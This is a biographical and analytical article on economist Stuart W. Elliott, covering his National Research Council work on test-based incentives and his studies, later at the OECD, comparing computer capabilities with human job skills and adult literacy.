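# Stuart W. Elliott: a career from the US National Academies to the OECD

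## Training in economics and psychology, and work on educational testing at the National Research Council

Stuart W. Elliott is an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body that compares the policies and statistics of its mostly wealthy member countries. According to his OECD speaker profile, *Stuart W. Elliott*, he leads development of the AI Capability Indicators, a set of scales that rate AI against human abilities. He has studied which work skills computers can reproduce since the late 1990s. For much of that time, his main job was at the National Research Council (NRC), the arm of the US National Academies that ran expert studies to advise government, where he directed studies of tests for people. That background matters because rating AI on a human scale raises an old problem in educational testing: how much one can infer about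 an ability from performance on a limited set of questions.

### Education and thesis

Elliott earned a BA in economics at Columbia University and a doctorate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then did postdoctoral training in cognitive psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the OECD's conference biography *Stuart Elliott* (2023). He received the doctorate in 1992, with the economist Michael J. Piore as his adviser. His thesis, *Steps toward a psychological calculus for game theory* (Elliott, 1992), already drew on psychology, applying a model of categorization, the sorting of things into kinds, to the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

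In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who follow their own interest get 1 point each instead of 3. Standard game theory assumes that players know the payoffs, work out the consequences of every option and expect the other player to do the same, so it predicts that both will defect in a single round.

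Repetition changes the calculation because a player can now punish defection. An opponent using the strategy called grim trigger cooperates until the other player first defects, then always defects. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, steady cooperation against this opponent brings an expected 3/(1 − δ) points. Defection brings 5 points at once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal at δ = 0.5, and above that a rational player cooperates. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played against a robot they knew to follow this strategy, had the same threshold. Using a robot simplified matters, because between two people the theory allows many equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone), and each player has to guess what the other will do.

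Categorization offers an account of how people make that guess. Jehiel and Mohlin (2025), two economists who study categories in games, propose that people group situations that seem alike, treat the members of a group in the same way, and extrapolate from past interactions to predict what others will do. A player might group all rounds that followed a mutual defection and expect another defection because that is what usually came next. Whether the player cooperates then depends on these groupings, as well as on the payoffs and δ. The phrase "psychological calculus" in Elliott's title fits this programme, which keeps the mathematics but replaces the perfectly calculating player with a description of how people think.

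### The National Research Council and its testing board

After MIT, Elliott held a research fellowship in cognitive psychology and economics at Carnegie Mellon, was a visiting scholar at the Russell Sage Foundation, and worked as an economist for several private consulting firms. The staff biographies in the National Research Council's (NRC) *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) list these posts without dates. According to his biography there, he had directed the NRC's Board on Testing and Assessment (BOTA) "since 2003". He may have joined the NRC earlier, since the biography dates only the directorship. He still held the post in June 2007, when *Job Skills of the Future in Researchers' Crystal Ball* (Cech, 2007) reported on a workshop where he presented a projection of computers' effect on jobs. The board's membership list for 2010–2011 also names him as director.

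The National Research Council created the Board on Testing and Assessment in 1993 to bring scientific expertise to testing in education, the workplace and the military. Its members came from psychometrics (the statistics of mental measurement), psychology, linguistics, economics, law and several other fields, according to *Lessons Learned About Testing*, the council's booklet on the board's first ten years. The board usually convened a separate committee of volunteer experts to write each study. Committee members were chosen to represent different viewpoints and had to reach a consensus.

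Staff such as Elliott directed the work but were not responsible for its conclusions, as the 2011 incentives study shows. Seventeen outside experts served on the committee, two of whom left before the end. Elliott was study director, and another staff member, Naomi Chudowsky, worked with the members to turn their discussions into a first draft. Outside reviewers commented on the draft, but they did not see the final version and were not asked to endorse it. The National Research Council states in the preface that responsibility for the content lay entirely with the committee and the institution. Elliott's name is on the cover as an editor, next to the chair's, but the findings cannot be taken as his personal opinions.

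According to his OECD biography, he also led studies at the Academies on the assessment of science and "21st century skills" (a loose label for abilities such as communication and problem solving), applications of information technology, occupational preparation and certification, and the measurement of productivity.

### The 2011 report on test-based incentives

The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) took most of a decade. The Board on Testing and Assessment (BOTA) took up the subject in 2002, the year before Elliott became its director. The No Child Left Behind Act was then in its early stages. This federal law required schools to show progress in the share of students who reached "proficiency" on tests, or face possible restructuring. Board members from different disciplines saw the policy differently, and economists and specialists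 in educational measurement seemed to disagree in their writing about whether it would work. The board held workshops in 2003 and 2005. In early 2007 the NRC appointed a committee under Michael Hout, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, with money from the Carnegie Corporation and the Hewlett Foundation.

The committee examined how attaching explicit consequences to test results affects learning. Those consequences could apply to schools, teachers' pay, or students who must pass an exit exam to graduate. Members deliberately excluded the effect of publishing results alone, which may also push schools to improve. They acknowledged that some readers would have wanted it included, but said they lacked the capacity to cover it properly.

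The committee drew its theory from both of Elliott's fields, economics and psychology. Economists had long studied employers who cannot observe the full value of a worker's output and so reward the part that is easy to count. Workers respond by producing more of that part. Programmers rewarded for the length of their programs write longer programs, and surgeons penalised for high death rates take less risky cases. Schools that must raise their number of "proficient" students give extra attention to those just below the line. Psychologists had found that the effect of a reward depends on how it is presented. The committee could make little use of that finding, because no large school programme allowed it to compare different ways of presenting the same incentive.

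Tests are prone to this kind of distortion because they cover only part of a subject. Test makers narrow the material in four steps. They define the domain, list the content and skills within it, set the number and type of questions, and keep only the questions that work well in trials with students. This process tends to exclude difficult, open-ended material. The National Research Council gives a hypothetical case in which a test reflects three-quarters of eighth-grade mathematics. If a teacher moves time from the missing quarter to the rest, the result is what specialists call score inflation. Scores will rise, but students may learn less of what the test leaves out, and nobody can tell that from the scores.

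Some of the better evidence that this happens comes from Kentucky. Between 1992 and 1994 fourth-grade reading scores rose fast on the state's high-stakes test, with no matching gain on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that carries no consequences for schools. In mathematics, Kentucky's NAEP gains were about a quarter of the gains on the state test, and no better than those of other states. When researchers asked Kentucky teachers to explain the rise in their own schools, over half said familiarity with the test had contributed a great deal, while only 16 percent said the same of broad improvements in knowledge and skill. In a separate study of a large district, researchers gave students an old test four years after the district had replaced it, and found that scores on it had fallen over those years while scores on the new test had risen.

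For this reason the committee looked for results on tests other than those tied to the incentives. It also considered only research that could show cause and effect. In practice, this meant research with a comparison group, according to the National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2012), a short brief on the same study. Fifteen incentive programmes met these criteria, including No Child Left Behind, its state predecessors, high school exit exams, and experiments with rewards in the United States and abroad.

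The effects were small, and effectively zero for a number of programmes. School-level incentives like those in No Child Left Behind did comparatively well, raising achievement by around 0.08 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain moves a student from the middle to about the 53rd percentile. The gains were mostly in elementary school mathematics. The best available estimate was that exit exams lowered the graduation rate by 2 percentage points without raising achievement. Several experiments that offered rewards for graduating, without changing the graduation standard, had more hopeful results.

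The committee advised governments to use test-based incentives with caution, to evaluate every new programme, and to keep such experiments from displacing investment in the rest of the education system. It did not recommend dropping the incentives. Sparks (2011), in *Panel Finds Few Learning Benefits in High-Stakes Exams*, reported that the study raised "serious concerns" while Congress was debating the next version of the accountability law.

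The angriest response came from Richard Phelps, a testing researcher who had spent a decade on his own review of the literature. In *The Rot Festers*, he accused BOTA of being controlled by education researchers who were hostile to high-stakes testing, cited one another and wrote as if no other work existed. By his count, the committee relied on 18 studies. He had analysed 640 effects from 177 quantitative studies published between 1910 and 2010, and for the years 1990 to 2005 he found a mean effect of 0.82 standard deviations, ten times the committee's figure. An effect that large would move the middle student to roughly the 79th percentile. *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research*, a table in the Nonpartisan Education Review, lists earlier studies, going back to 1925, to counter the committee's statement that policy makers "do not yet know" how to use such incentives consistently.

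Much of the gap arises because the two sides reviewed different evidence. Phelps reviewed the effect of testing on achievement in general, and the work his camp lists as neglected includes classroom experiments on how often teachers should test. The committee wanted to know the overall effect of attaching explicit consequences to tests. Phelps argued that the 0.08 came from a synthesis of 14 cross-state studies, the type least likely to show a strong effect because so much else affects a whole state's schools. He is probably right that a focused experiment would find a larger effect. But legislators in 2011 were deciding about programmes for whole states, so the smaller figure seems to us the relevant one.

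His complaint about tone is more justified. The committee explained that it had limited the scope to keep the study feasible, that some programmes were too new to have been evaluated, and that few of the studies it used had existed when BOTA began in 2002. Its first conclusion covers only programmes "that have been carefully studied". But the broader statement about what policy makers know has no such limit, and a reader could easily take it to mean that nobody had done serious work on the question before. The charge that the NRC picked only like-minded people is harder to accept, because the committee included several economists, a law school dean and an official of the California education department.

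Phelps also disputed the account of score inflation. He blamed lax security, arguing that teachers who see the same test forms year after year, or who give the test to their own classes, can raise scores whether or not anything depends on them. He found no inflation on college admission and licensing tests, which have high stakes and tight security. His argument is reasonable for cheating and reused questions, but it does less to explain the Kentucky teachers who credited practice materials, since a teacher can drill students on last year's published questions without breaking any rule. Admission tests also have high stakes for students but seldom for teachers. Lax security and high stakes may well both contribute to inflation. Phelps's objection to the committee's remedy is stronger, because a second test without consequences is a useful check only if it is kept as secure as the first.

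### What a test score can and cannot show

BOTA's committees had also dealt with a more basic limit than the effect of incentives on scores. Even when nobody is trying to raise it, a score is an estimate. Someone who knows a subject unevenly will do better on one selection of questions than on another, and luck, mood and scoring errors add to the uncertainty. The National Research Council booklet therefore advises against basing any high-stakes decision about a person on a single score. It also argues that tests are often the most objective way to compare large groups across places and times, and that any alternative should meet the same standard of accuracy and fairness.

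In the booklet, validity means the degree to which a judgement based on a score is defensible. It applies to a particular use of a test, so using the same test for another purpose requires new evidence. A test can be precise enough to describe the average level of a school district but too imprecise to decide whether one child should repeat a grade. NAEP's designers test a sample of students and give different students different questions. This lets them cover hundreds of tasks and describe the country's students as a whole, but NAEP cannot measure any individual student's achievement. To get individual results, the designers would have to give everyone equivalent forms, which would narrow the range of material.

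Panels of educators, policy makers and test makers decide where score levels such as "basic", "proficient" and "advanced" begin. They use established methods but rely largely on their informed judgement, though people outside the field often assume that the levels reflect some absolute truth.

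## Early studies of computers and jobs, 1997 to 2014

Elliott began studying computers and jobs before he ran the testing board. In 1997–98, while a research fellow at Carnegie Mellon, he held a fellowship at the Russell Sage Foundation, which supports social science research. He set out to find whether commercial computers could reproduce human work skills in the coming decades. According to the foundation's summary, he asked whether computers would compete only with less skilled workers, what share of the labour force they would displace, how they would affect the productivity of more skilled workers, and whether they would go on to perform at ever higher levels in every field. He planned to compare computer science research with analyses of the skill levels of occupations, and he used the same approach in his studies of 2007 and 2014.

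### The 2007 pilot study

Elliott presented "Projecting the Impact of Computers on Work in 2030" at a National Academies workshop on future skills in May and June 2007. He chose 2030 because he expected that computers might force major changes in education, which schools would need at least a decade to make. The economist David Autor had described to the same workshop the changes technology had already caused. Elliott thought that researchers who only looked back might notice a large change too late for schools to respond. *Promising New Data and Research Methods*, a chapter of the National Academies' workshop summary, describes his approach to projecting future changes.

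Elliott needed a list of human abilities and a measure of how much of each ability a job requires. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, has both. In 2007 it was gathering data on 812 occupations. Surveys of workers supply most of the information, but trained analysts rate the abilities, because many people find the definitions hard to understand. The ratings run from 1 to 7, and each scale has a few "anchoring tasks" that show what the numbers mean. On the scale for written comprehension, understanding highway signs is at level 2, an apartment lease at level 4, and an instruction book on repairing missile guidance systems at level 6. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is at level 1, packing oranges in crates as fast as possible at level 4, and open heart surgery at level 7. A rater can use these anchors to place other tasks on the scale, including those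 a computer performs.

Elliott started with O*NET's 52 abilities and set aside 30 in which he believed computers already outperformed people. He sorted the other 22 into language, reasoning, vision and movement. He looked through recent issues of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* for research described in enough detail to compare with the anchors. One project aimed to provide customer service for sales and repairs, and another to describe in words the movement of cars in a traffic video. He assumed that developers would finish such systems within ten years and that employers would adopt them widely over the following ten. On this basis he put computers' language ability in 2030 at level 4, the level for writing a letter of recommendation. He used the same steps to put reasoning at level 5 and both vision and movement at level 3.

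His projections also relied on Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 18 months. If that rate held, he said, computers would be able to do all current human work by 2100 or even 2050, Cech reported.

The last step was to compare these levels with what each occupation required.

| | Language | Reasoning | Vision | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
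| Computers, projected for 2030 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Top executives | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| K-12 teachers | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Elliott projected no major impact on top executives, because they need one level more than the projected computers in both language and vision. He projected that computers could substitute for most teachers, who need no more than the computers would have on any of the four scales. These results depend heavily on differences of one level, since computers would have fallen short of teachers if projected at level 3 in language, and would have matched executives if projected one level higher in both language and vision.

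Elliott had data for 93 of the 96 groups in the federal classification of occupations, according to SSTI, a US organisation that follows science and technology policy. Overall, he found that computers could displace workers in occupations with 60 percent of 2004 employment. The figure was 6 percent for legal work, 10 percent for both health practitioners and scientists, and 11 percent for architects and engineers. It was 74 percent for education, training and library work, 88 percent for food service, 90 percent for office work and 93 percent for sales. The last three groups held 36 percent of all jobs and accounted for more than half of the 60 percent.

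"Displacement" here means the share of existing jobs whose current skill requirements computers could meet. It leaves out changes to the jobs themselves, such as employers redesigning an occupation around harder tasks, and it is not a forecast of unemployment. But Elliott did speculate in the paper that some people might become "essentially unemployable" because they couldn't compete with computers even if they worked for free. If most people ended up in this position, he suggested, society might have to help them find income and satisfaction outside paid work.

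### Caveats and criticisms

Elliott told the workshop that he was not claiming the results were right and wanted help improving the method. He called the pilot a "coarse approximation" of the full analysis he was proposing. He did not expect 60 percent of workers to be unemployed in 2030, but thought most would need "unprecedented investments in education" to stay ahead of computers. Schools might replace teachers at current ability levels with more able ones, he said, but there would still be teachers. He acknowledged that he had looked only at cognitive abilities, whereas teachers also have a social and emotional role, and suggested extending the method to cover it.

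At the workshop, Helen Ladd, an economist at Duke University, called Elliott's projection for teaching "a little absurd". She asked who would keep programming the computers, and said that nobody had developed software for what teachers do, which differs from one classroom to the next. Dixie Sommers of the Bureau of Labor Statistics presented an official projection that the same group of education jobs would grow by 20 percent between 2004 and 2014. This does not strictly conflict with Elliott's projection, which was about what computers could do rather than about employment.

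A blogger at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, had a similar first reaction to a draft of the paper. In *I for one welcome our new computer overlords*, the blogger suspected that the method undervalued tacit knowledge and the social side of work. The low figures for repairers (12 percent) and protective services (16 percent) changed the blogger's mind, since a method that undervalues teachers should not overvalue repairers. We think the first reaction was the better one. None of the four scales measures social ability, so something else must have kept the figure for repairers low, most likely vision and movement. O*NET rates social skills too, placing counselling depressed patients in a crisis at level 6, but lists them separately from the abilities Elliott used.

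Kenneth Spenner, a Duke sociologist whom the organisers had asked to respond, gave the most thorough criticism. He called the 60 percent figure "astounding" and said the method rested on "absolutely heroic assumptions". He objected that Elliott had chosen the articles himself, and that they might not represent the state of the field. He also objected that Elliott had rated the computers by himself, using what Spenner called "dead reckoning". Spenner proposed that AI experts review the choice of articles, and that trained job analysts rate the systems as if they were rating an occupation. He also wondered whether O*NET's abilities were the right measure of skill, and whether memory, power use and heat might slow the growth of computing.

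The reliance on a single rater seems to us the most serious of these problems, because so much depends on a difference of one point on the rating scale. O*NET takes more care with its own ratings. In a later round, eight analysts rated the abilities of each occupation, and O*NET flagged any rating on which they disagreed too much. Elliott was comparing the average ratings of a trained panel with ratings he made alone.

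Spenner's other objections were about economics. In Elliott's model, employers adopted technology "swiftly, smoothly, and efficiently", but the history of railways and electricity was much more uneven. The model left out the cost of switching and opposition from workers, and in it technology could affect jobs only by destroying them. Spenner gave the example of digital telephone switching. Applied thirty years earlier, Elliott's method would have correctly predicted the loss of telephone operators' jobs but missed the call centres and telemarketing firms that the technology made possible. Spenner also knew of no technology in the past 200 years that had only eliminated occupations and raised skill demands, as the model assumed computers would.

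These are good reasons not to read the 60 percent as a forecast of jobs lost, but Elliott defined it as an estimate of what computers could do, and they weaken that estimate less. Spenner himself concluded that the approach had "great promise" and was worth improving.

### "Anticipating a Luddite Revival"

Elliott published a new version in 2014 as *Anticipating a Luddite Revival*, an article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*. The title refers to the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. This time he sampled articles from 2003 to 2012 in *AI Magazine* and *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, which describe systems in some detail but in terms a nonspecialist can follow. To guard against excessive optimism, he looked for the limits of each system, such as a narrow range of topics or simple surroundings.

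He found 15 articles on language, 21 on reasoning, 22 on vision and 17 on movement, with much overlap. The language systems could typically handle the equivalent of a few pages of text, and one gave a conference talk and took questions from the audience. Reasoning systems often did very well in narrow fields, and one matched the average score of advanced high-school students on a chemistry exam. None of the reasoning systems from the first five years showed anything like common sense, but some later ones used information from the Web to deal with a wide range of topics. Robots drove in traffic, grasped lettuces, collected rubbish from public streets and fetched drinks and laundry in an apartment.

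Elliott judged that these systems were at roughly level 4 in all four areas. To compare them with jobs, he paired language with reasoning and vision with movement, and used each occupation's highest ability rating in each pair. About 81 percent of jobs required no more than level 4 in either pair. A later academic chapter, *Projecting the Impact of Information Technology on Work and Skills* (2017), estimated that 82 percent of employment was potentially vulnerable to displacement.

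The total had risen from 60 to 81 percent even though Elliott now rated reasoning one level lower. The higher level for vision and movement, 4 instead of 3, probably explains most of the increase. Education, however, went from being among the groups that computers could largely displace in 2007 to being one of the fields that might have to expand to absorb displaced workers in 2014. This is most likely because Elliott now used each occupation's highest rating, which makes it harder for a computer to qualify. If a choice like that can reverse the result for teachers, the method is not reliable enough to support many conclusions about individual occupations.

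Most of the article is about what would happen to the displaced workers. Economists usually say that such workers will find other jobs, and Elliott agreed that this was possible in principle. Agriculture once employed roughly 80 percent of American workers and now employs a few percent. But that change took a century and a half, and this one might take only several decades. The remaining jobs would also be harder. Tasks at level 6, such as O*NET's examples of designing an aircraft wing or writing an advanced economics textbook, are difficult for many people as well as for computers. Elliott found it hard to imagine most of the labour force moving into health care, education, science, engineering and law. Computers would also keep improving and might reach level 6. Retraining could therefore fail even if workers had the time and money for it, and the country would then have to reconsider the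 role of paid employment in distributing income.

This argument is weakest in its claim about people, because O*NET rates what jobs require. A cashier in a level 4 job may be capable of much more, and Elliott had no data on how many workers could reach level 6. He later based the same argument on adults' scores from literacy tests (Elliott, 2018).

The new version addressed some of Spenner's criticisms. Elliott relied on systems that researchers had already demonstrated instead of extrapolating the growth of processing power. His choice of articles was broader and easier to check, although they still came from magazines that tend to report successes. He noted that even electronic invoicing can take decades to spread, and he declined to predict when employers would widely use a given capability. But he did not mention having AI experts review the sample or using a second rater. He considered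 workers moving between existing fields, but not the creation of new occupations, which Spenner had illustrated with call centres. He also still assumed that the jobs left for people would be the harder ones. In 2018 he acknowledged that technology can have the opposite effect, as when nineteenth-century machines replaced craftwork with more standardised tasks.

### The 2007 projection in 2026

In language, the 2007 projection was too low. By late 2026 the leading AI models do far more than write a letter of recommendation. They can explain advanced genetics to first-year students, which O*NET places at level 6. They have also passed the projected level 5 in reasoning, since they can work out a diagnosis from many different laboratory results, another level 6 task. Spenner had worried that computing might advance more slowly than Elliott assumed. In these two areas AI went past the projected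 level with four years to spare. (O*NET has since modernised its anchors, and the difficult manual in its reading scale is now about repairing AI systems.)

These levels call for some caution, because each anchor is a single example meant to show where a person stands. Someone who can lecture on genetics can almost certainly take a telephone message, but an AI model that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easier one. BOTA's principle that each new use of a test needs new evidence applies here too.

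Vision and movement are harder to judge. Michael Handel, a sociologist who had also spoken at the 2007 workshop, wrote in 2022 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics that robots were already cleaning floors, working in warehouses, patrolling malls and laying bricks. Level 3 by 2030 therefore looks plausible. But a robot built for one setting may not work in another, whereas O*NET is based on the assumption that a person can use the same ability anywhere.

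Employment has changed much less than AI's abilities. The table compares Elliott's figures for the larger groups, and for legal work, with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data tables for the overview of May 2024 occupational employment and wages*. The shares are only roughly comparable because the government revised its classification of occupations between the two sets of figures.

| Occupational group | Projected displacement by 2030 (%) | Share of jobs, 2004 (%) | Share of jobs, May 2024 (%) |
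|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 93 | 11 | 8.7 |
| Office and administrative support | 90 | 17 | 11.8 |
| Food preparation and serving | 88 | 8 | 8.8 |
| Education, training and library | 74 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Transportation and material moving | 64 | 7 | 8.9 |
| Production | 53 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Management | 41 | 6 | 7.1 |
| Health care practitioners | 10 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Legal | 6 | 1 | 0.8 |

Office work has lost nearly a third of its share of employment, and sales about a fifth. Elliott thought both groups were highly vulnerable. But food service and transportation have grown, and education has barely changed. A smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2004 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* counted 13.5 million sales jobs. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts total employment at 155.5 million in May 2025. If sales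 kept its 2024 share, there were again about 13.5 million sales jobs.

Much of the decline in office work may also have little to do with recent AI. Handel examined occupations that writers on automation often cite as at risk, using employment data from 1999 and projections to 2029. He found little evidence that job losses were accelerating overall, and pointed out that older technologies such as office software and online shopping were still affecting employment. His explanations resemble Spenner's. Automation can lower prices and so increase demand, and employers can give workers new tasks when a machine takes over the old ones. His study came out before AI models like today's were in wide use, so it cannot show how they affect jobs now.

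The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, the Daily Herald reported in May 2026. Elliott had based his language rating partly on a research project in customer service, and Spenner had used call centres as his example of the new work that Elliott's method would miss. Economists at Goldman Sachs found that job openings had fallen below their pre-pandemic level in occupations where AI could most easily replace workers, and had fallen more gradually in other occupations. The OECD published its own measure of occupations' exposure to AI in 2026.

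Even so, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will fall by only 3.9 percent in office work and 2.0 percent in sales over the decade to 2034, and rise by 0.6 percent in education.

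## The move to the OECD and the 2017 report on computers and adult skills

Elliott's early studies had two weaknesses that he could not fix alone. He had rated the computers' abilities himself, and he had no data on how many workers could manage the harder jobs he expected to remain. The OECD could help with the second problem because it had tested the everyday reading, arithmetic and computer skills of adults in dozens of countries. In 2016 Elliott asked 11 computer scientists to judge whether computers could answer the questions on that test. This let him compare computers with people instead of with job requirements, as he had done before.

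### Two affiliations

By 2015 Elliott was writing for the OECD. *Adults, Computers and Problem Solving* (Chung and Elliott, 2015) analysed the part of the test that deals with computers. The Russell Sage Foundation, where he had held a fellowship in 1997–98, then awarded him $26,740 for the experts' meeting. The award page, *Comparing the Skill Levels of Computers with the Skills Possessed By Adults*, lists him at the OECD.

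Yet he continued to appear under his American affiliation. He spoke at a Paris conference in October 2017 as a representative of the US National Academies, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the labour market* (2017), and signed a post on the OECD's blog with the same affiliation. The programme of the Computing Research Association's *Summit on Technology and Jobs* (2017), held in Washington that December, lists him under "NAS". In autumn 2018 he signed an essay in Issues in Science and Technology as a scholar in the Academies' Division of Behavioral and Social Sciences and Education.

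The two affiliations overlapped for years. A later OECD staff page says he led its Future of Skills project and was "also a scholar" at the Academies, and a 2023 OECD biography has the same wording. Only his 2026 OECD biography places his work at the Academies "before the OECD". None gives a starting date or explains the arrangement, so he may have been on leave, on loan or working part-time. The simplest reading is that he worked at the OECD from about 2015 and kept a post or title at the Academies. There is no sign that he came on an OECD fellowship. His biographies mention none, and he is not on the OECD's list of Thomas J. Alexander fellows, researchers who use its education data, though that is only one scheme.

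The OECD has 38 member countries, according to BusinessLIVE's *OECD says AI ‘revolution’ likely to disrupt labour markets* (2023). It has no power over their schools and influences them mainly through comparisons and advice. Its Directorate for Education and Skills runs the PISA test for 15-year-olds and the adult test that Elliott used. It also reviews individual countries' skills policies. Within the directorate, the Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI) does more exploratory research. CERI's governing board supported Elliott's project and commented on it.

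### The Survey of Adult Skills

The adult test is the Survey of Adult Skills, usually known as PIAAC. It covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. An interviewer usually visits people at home, and the test and background questions together take one to two hours. The first round, in 2011–12, surveyed about 166,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 24 countries. The test questions use everyday material, such as job postings, emails, maps and budgets. They resemble tasks in many occupations but don't reproduce the work of any particular one.

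The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* explains that each question has a difficulty score on a 500-point scale, based on how many people answer it correctly, and each person has a score on the same scale. Someone who scores 300 has a 67 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 300. For literacy and numeracy, the OECD divides the scale into Levels 1 to 5, plus a group below Level 1. An adult at Level 3 will get about two-thirds of the Level 3 questions right, over 90 percent of those at Level 2 and less than 30 percent of those at Level 4.

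Elliott illustrated the levels with two literacy questions. The Level 3 question shows a web page about making international telephone calls and asks when a caller needs a particular code. The Level 4 question shows the results of a search for books on genetically modified food, with a short description of each, and asks which book finds problems with the arguments on both sides. Questions in the same set can differ in difficulty, and the OECD puts two from its "Library Search" set at 348 and 329.

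In 2012, half of working-age Americans scored at Level 2 or below, so they could not reliably answer either of Elliott's example questions. Only the 12 percent at Levels 4 and 5 could reliably answer the one about books.

### What the computer scientists judged

*Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) reported the judgements of the 11 computer scientists, who worked on language, reasoning, common sense, vision, machine learning and integrated systems. Other computer scientists, or social scientists who study AI and the economy, had recommended them. Several social scientists, including Frank Levy of MIT and Michael Handel, also reviewed the questions. At the 2007 workshop, Kenneth Spenner had wanted AI experts to review Elliott's choice of articles, and for the 2017 report such experts made the ratings themselves.

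The group first agreed to consider techniques that researchers had already demonstrated, even if no one had turned them into a product. They would allow up to about a year of work by several people, at a cost of no more than $1 million, to adapt a technique to the test. Elliott compared this effort to what a large company might spend on automating reading tasks that its staff often perform. Each expert then rated the questions alone, the group discussed the ratings, and Elliott's team averaged them.

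The whole meeting took two days, which left little time for detail. An expert who knew of a useful technique could mention an article about it, but the group could not work through the evidence and reach a shared view, according to the OECD. (It gave the experts more opportunity to exchange information when it repeated the exercise in 2021.)

On average, the experts rated computers' literacy at about Level 2. The result was the same when Elliott left out questions an expert was unsure about, kept only the questions on which the experts largely agreed, or dropped the experts with the most extreme views. These checks make it unlikely that one or two people determined the result, but they cannot detect a mistake the whole group shared. Averaging can also obscure the knowledge of the few people who have seen a new technique work.

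Elliott therefore looked for an upper bound in two ways. He counted a question as one computers could answer if at least three of the 11 experts thought so, and he asked three of the experts what computers would be able to do in ten years. Both methods put computers close to Level 3.

The experts explained that a computer could come close to answering the telephone question by searching the page for the code named in the question. That wouldn't work for the question about books, because no word in it picks out the right description. The computer would have to understand the question and each description, which the experts thought was beyond the techniques of the time. Language models have since removed that limit, but in 2016 it was a plausible reason for drawing the line between Levels 3 and 4.

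### The 62 percent

Elliott's best-known result combines these judgements with information on how people use the skills at work. Across OECD countries, 62 percent of workers used the PIAAC skills every day at a level that computers were "close to reproducing". Another 13 percent used them daily at a higher level, and 25 percent did not use them daily. In his OECD blog post *How can we tell if artificial intelligence threatens work?* (2017), Elliott gave the slightly different figure of 11 percent of adults above the level computers were approaching. That figure includes adults without jobs.

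The 62 percent figure depends heavily on the phrase "close to reproducing". The average judgement was Level 2, but the figure almost certainly includes everyone up to Level 3, the upper bound. The OECD's *The Future of Skills* (2018), a note for the G20 group of large economies, gives separate figures for the two levels. Citing Elliott's report, it puts about 30 percent of the workforce at or below the level of computers in 2016 and projects a rise to between 60 and 70 percent by 2026. Moving up one level thus roughly doubles the result. Elliott's 2007 study was just as sensitive to the choice of level, but the levels in the 2017 report came from a real test and he had checked the ratings in several ways.

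Some of the caution disappeared as the finding spread. Andreas Schleicher, who heads the education directorate, wrote in the foreword to the 2017 report that two-thirds of workers used the skills at a level "on a par with that of computers", which the experts' average did not support. The G20 note likewise presents the increase by 2026 as the OECD's expectation, without mentioning that only three people made ten-year projections.

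The same note has a much lower estimate of the risk to jobs, also based on PIAAC data. Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018) found that 14 percent of workers had a high risk of losing their jobs to automation and that another 34 percent faced major changes in their tasks. The two results are compatible because Nedelkoska and Quintini estimated the risk to whole jobs, while Elliott counted the people who use certain skills, even if those skills are a small part of their job. For example, a care worker who reads the rota every morning could be among his 62 percent, even though a computer that can read the rota can't do other parts of the job, such as washing patients.

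Elliott also compared the survey's results with those of a similar test in the 1990s. Workers at every level of literacy had become more likely to use it at work, but in most OECD countries a smaller share of the workforce was highly proficient. Most of the extra reading was being done by people with low or moderate skills, so Elliott thought many economists were wrong, in the case of literacy, to conclude from rising numbers of well-paid jobs that more people were doing highly skilled work. This correction seems fair and shows the value of testing a skill directly, but it leaves open whether the better-paid jobs required more of something else, such as specialised knowledge.

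### "Is This Time Different?"

In his 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work: Is This Time Different?*, Elliott tried to move beyond a debate between people who cited impressive new machines and people who cited history. As in 2014, he accepted that other work could in principle absorb displaced workers, but he focused on whether most people could learn to do it. Retraining is fairly easy if technology leaves simpler tasks, but if it leaves harder ones, retraining may be beyond many workers, and AI would then differ from earlier technologies.

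In literacy, for example, a computer at Level 1 would threaten few workers, since few adults read that poorly, but one at Level 3 would threaten most, because few adults read better. Education would help only to a limited extent. In the United States, 24 percent of adults with a degree that took at least two years were at Level 4 or 5, compared with 36 percent in Finland and 37 percent in Japan. Elliott told the 2017 conference that no country had an education system that brought even half of its adults above Level 3.

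Elliott questioned the common assurance that displaced workers would move into jobs requiring critical thinking and creativity. He found it hard to imagine anyone doing much of either without being able to answer the question about the books. His argument is persuasive, at least for office and professional work. But a cook or carpenter can be creative without being a strong reader, and new jobs need not require more literacy than old ones.

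Elliott acknowledged that PIAAC covers only three skills, the largest gap in his argument. Work also requires common sense, expert reasoning, vision, movement and social skills. Arthur Graesser, one of the 11 experts, thought people were still better at social interaction and at applying knowledge to new subjects. Elliott was less sure about social skills. He argued that computers could already recognise faces and respond to simple requests, while many people would struggle to conduct a sensitive negotiation or win over an angry customer. He did not claim to know whether computers' social skills were closer to the equivalent of Level 1 or Level 3 in literacy, and without knowing this, his argument could not show that this time was different.

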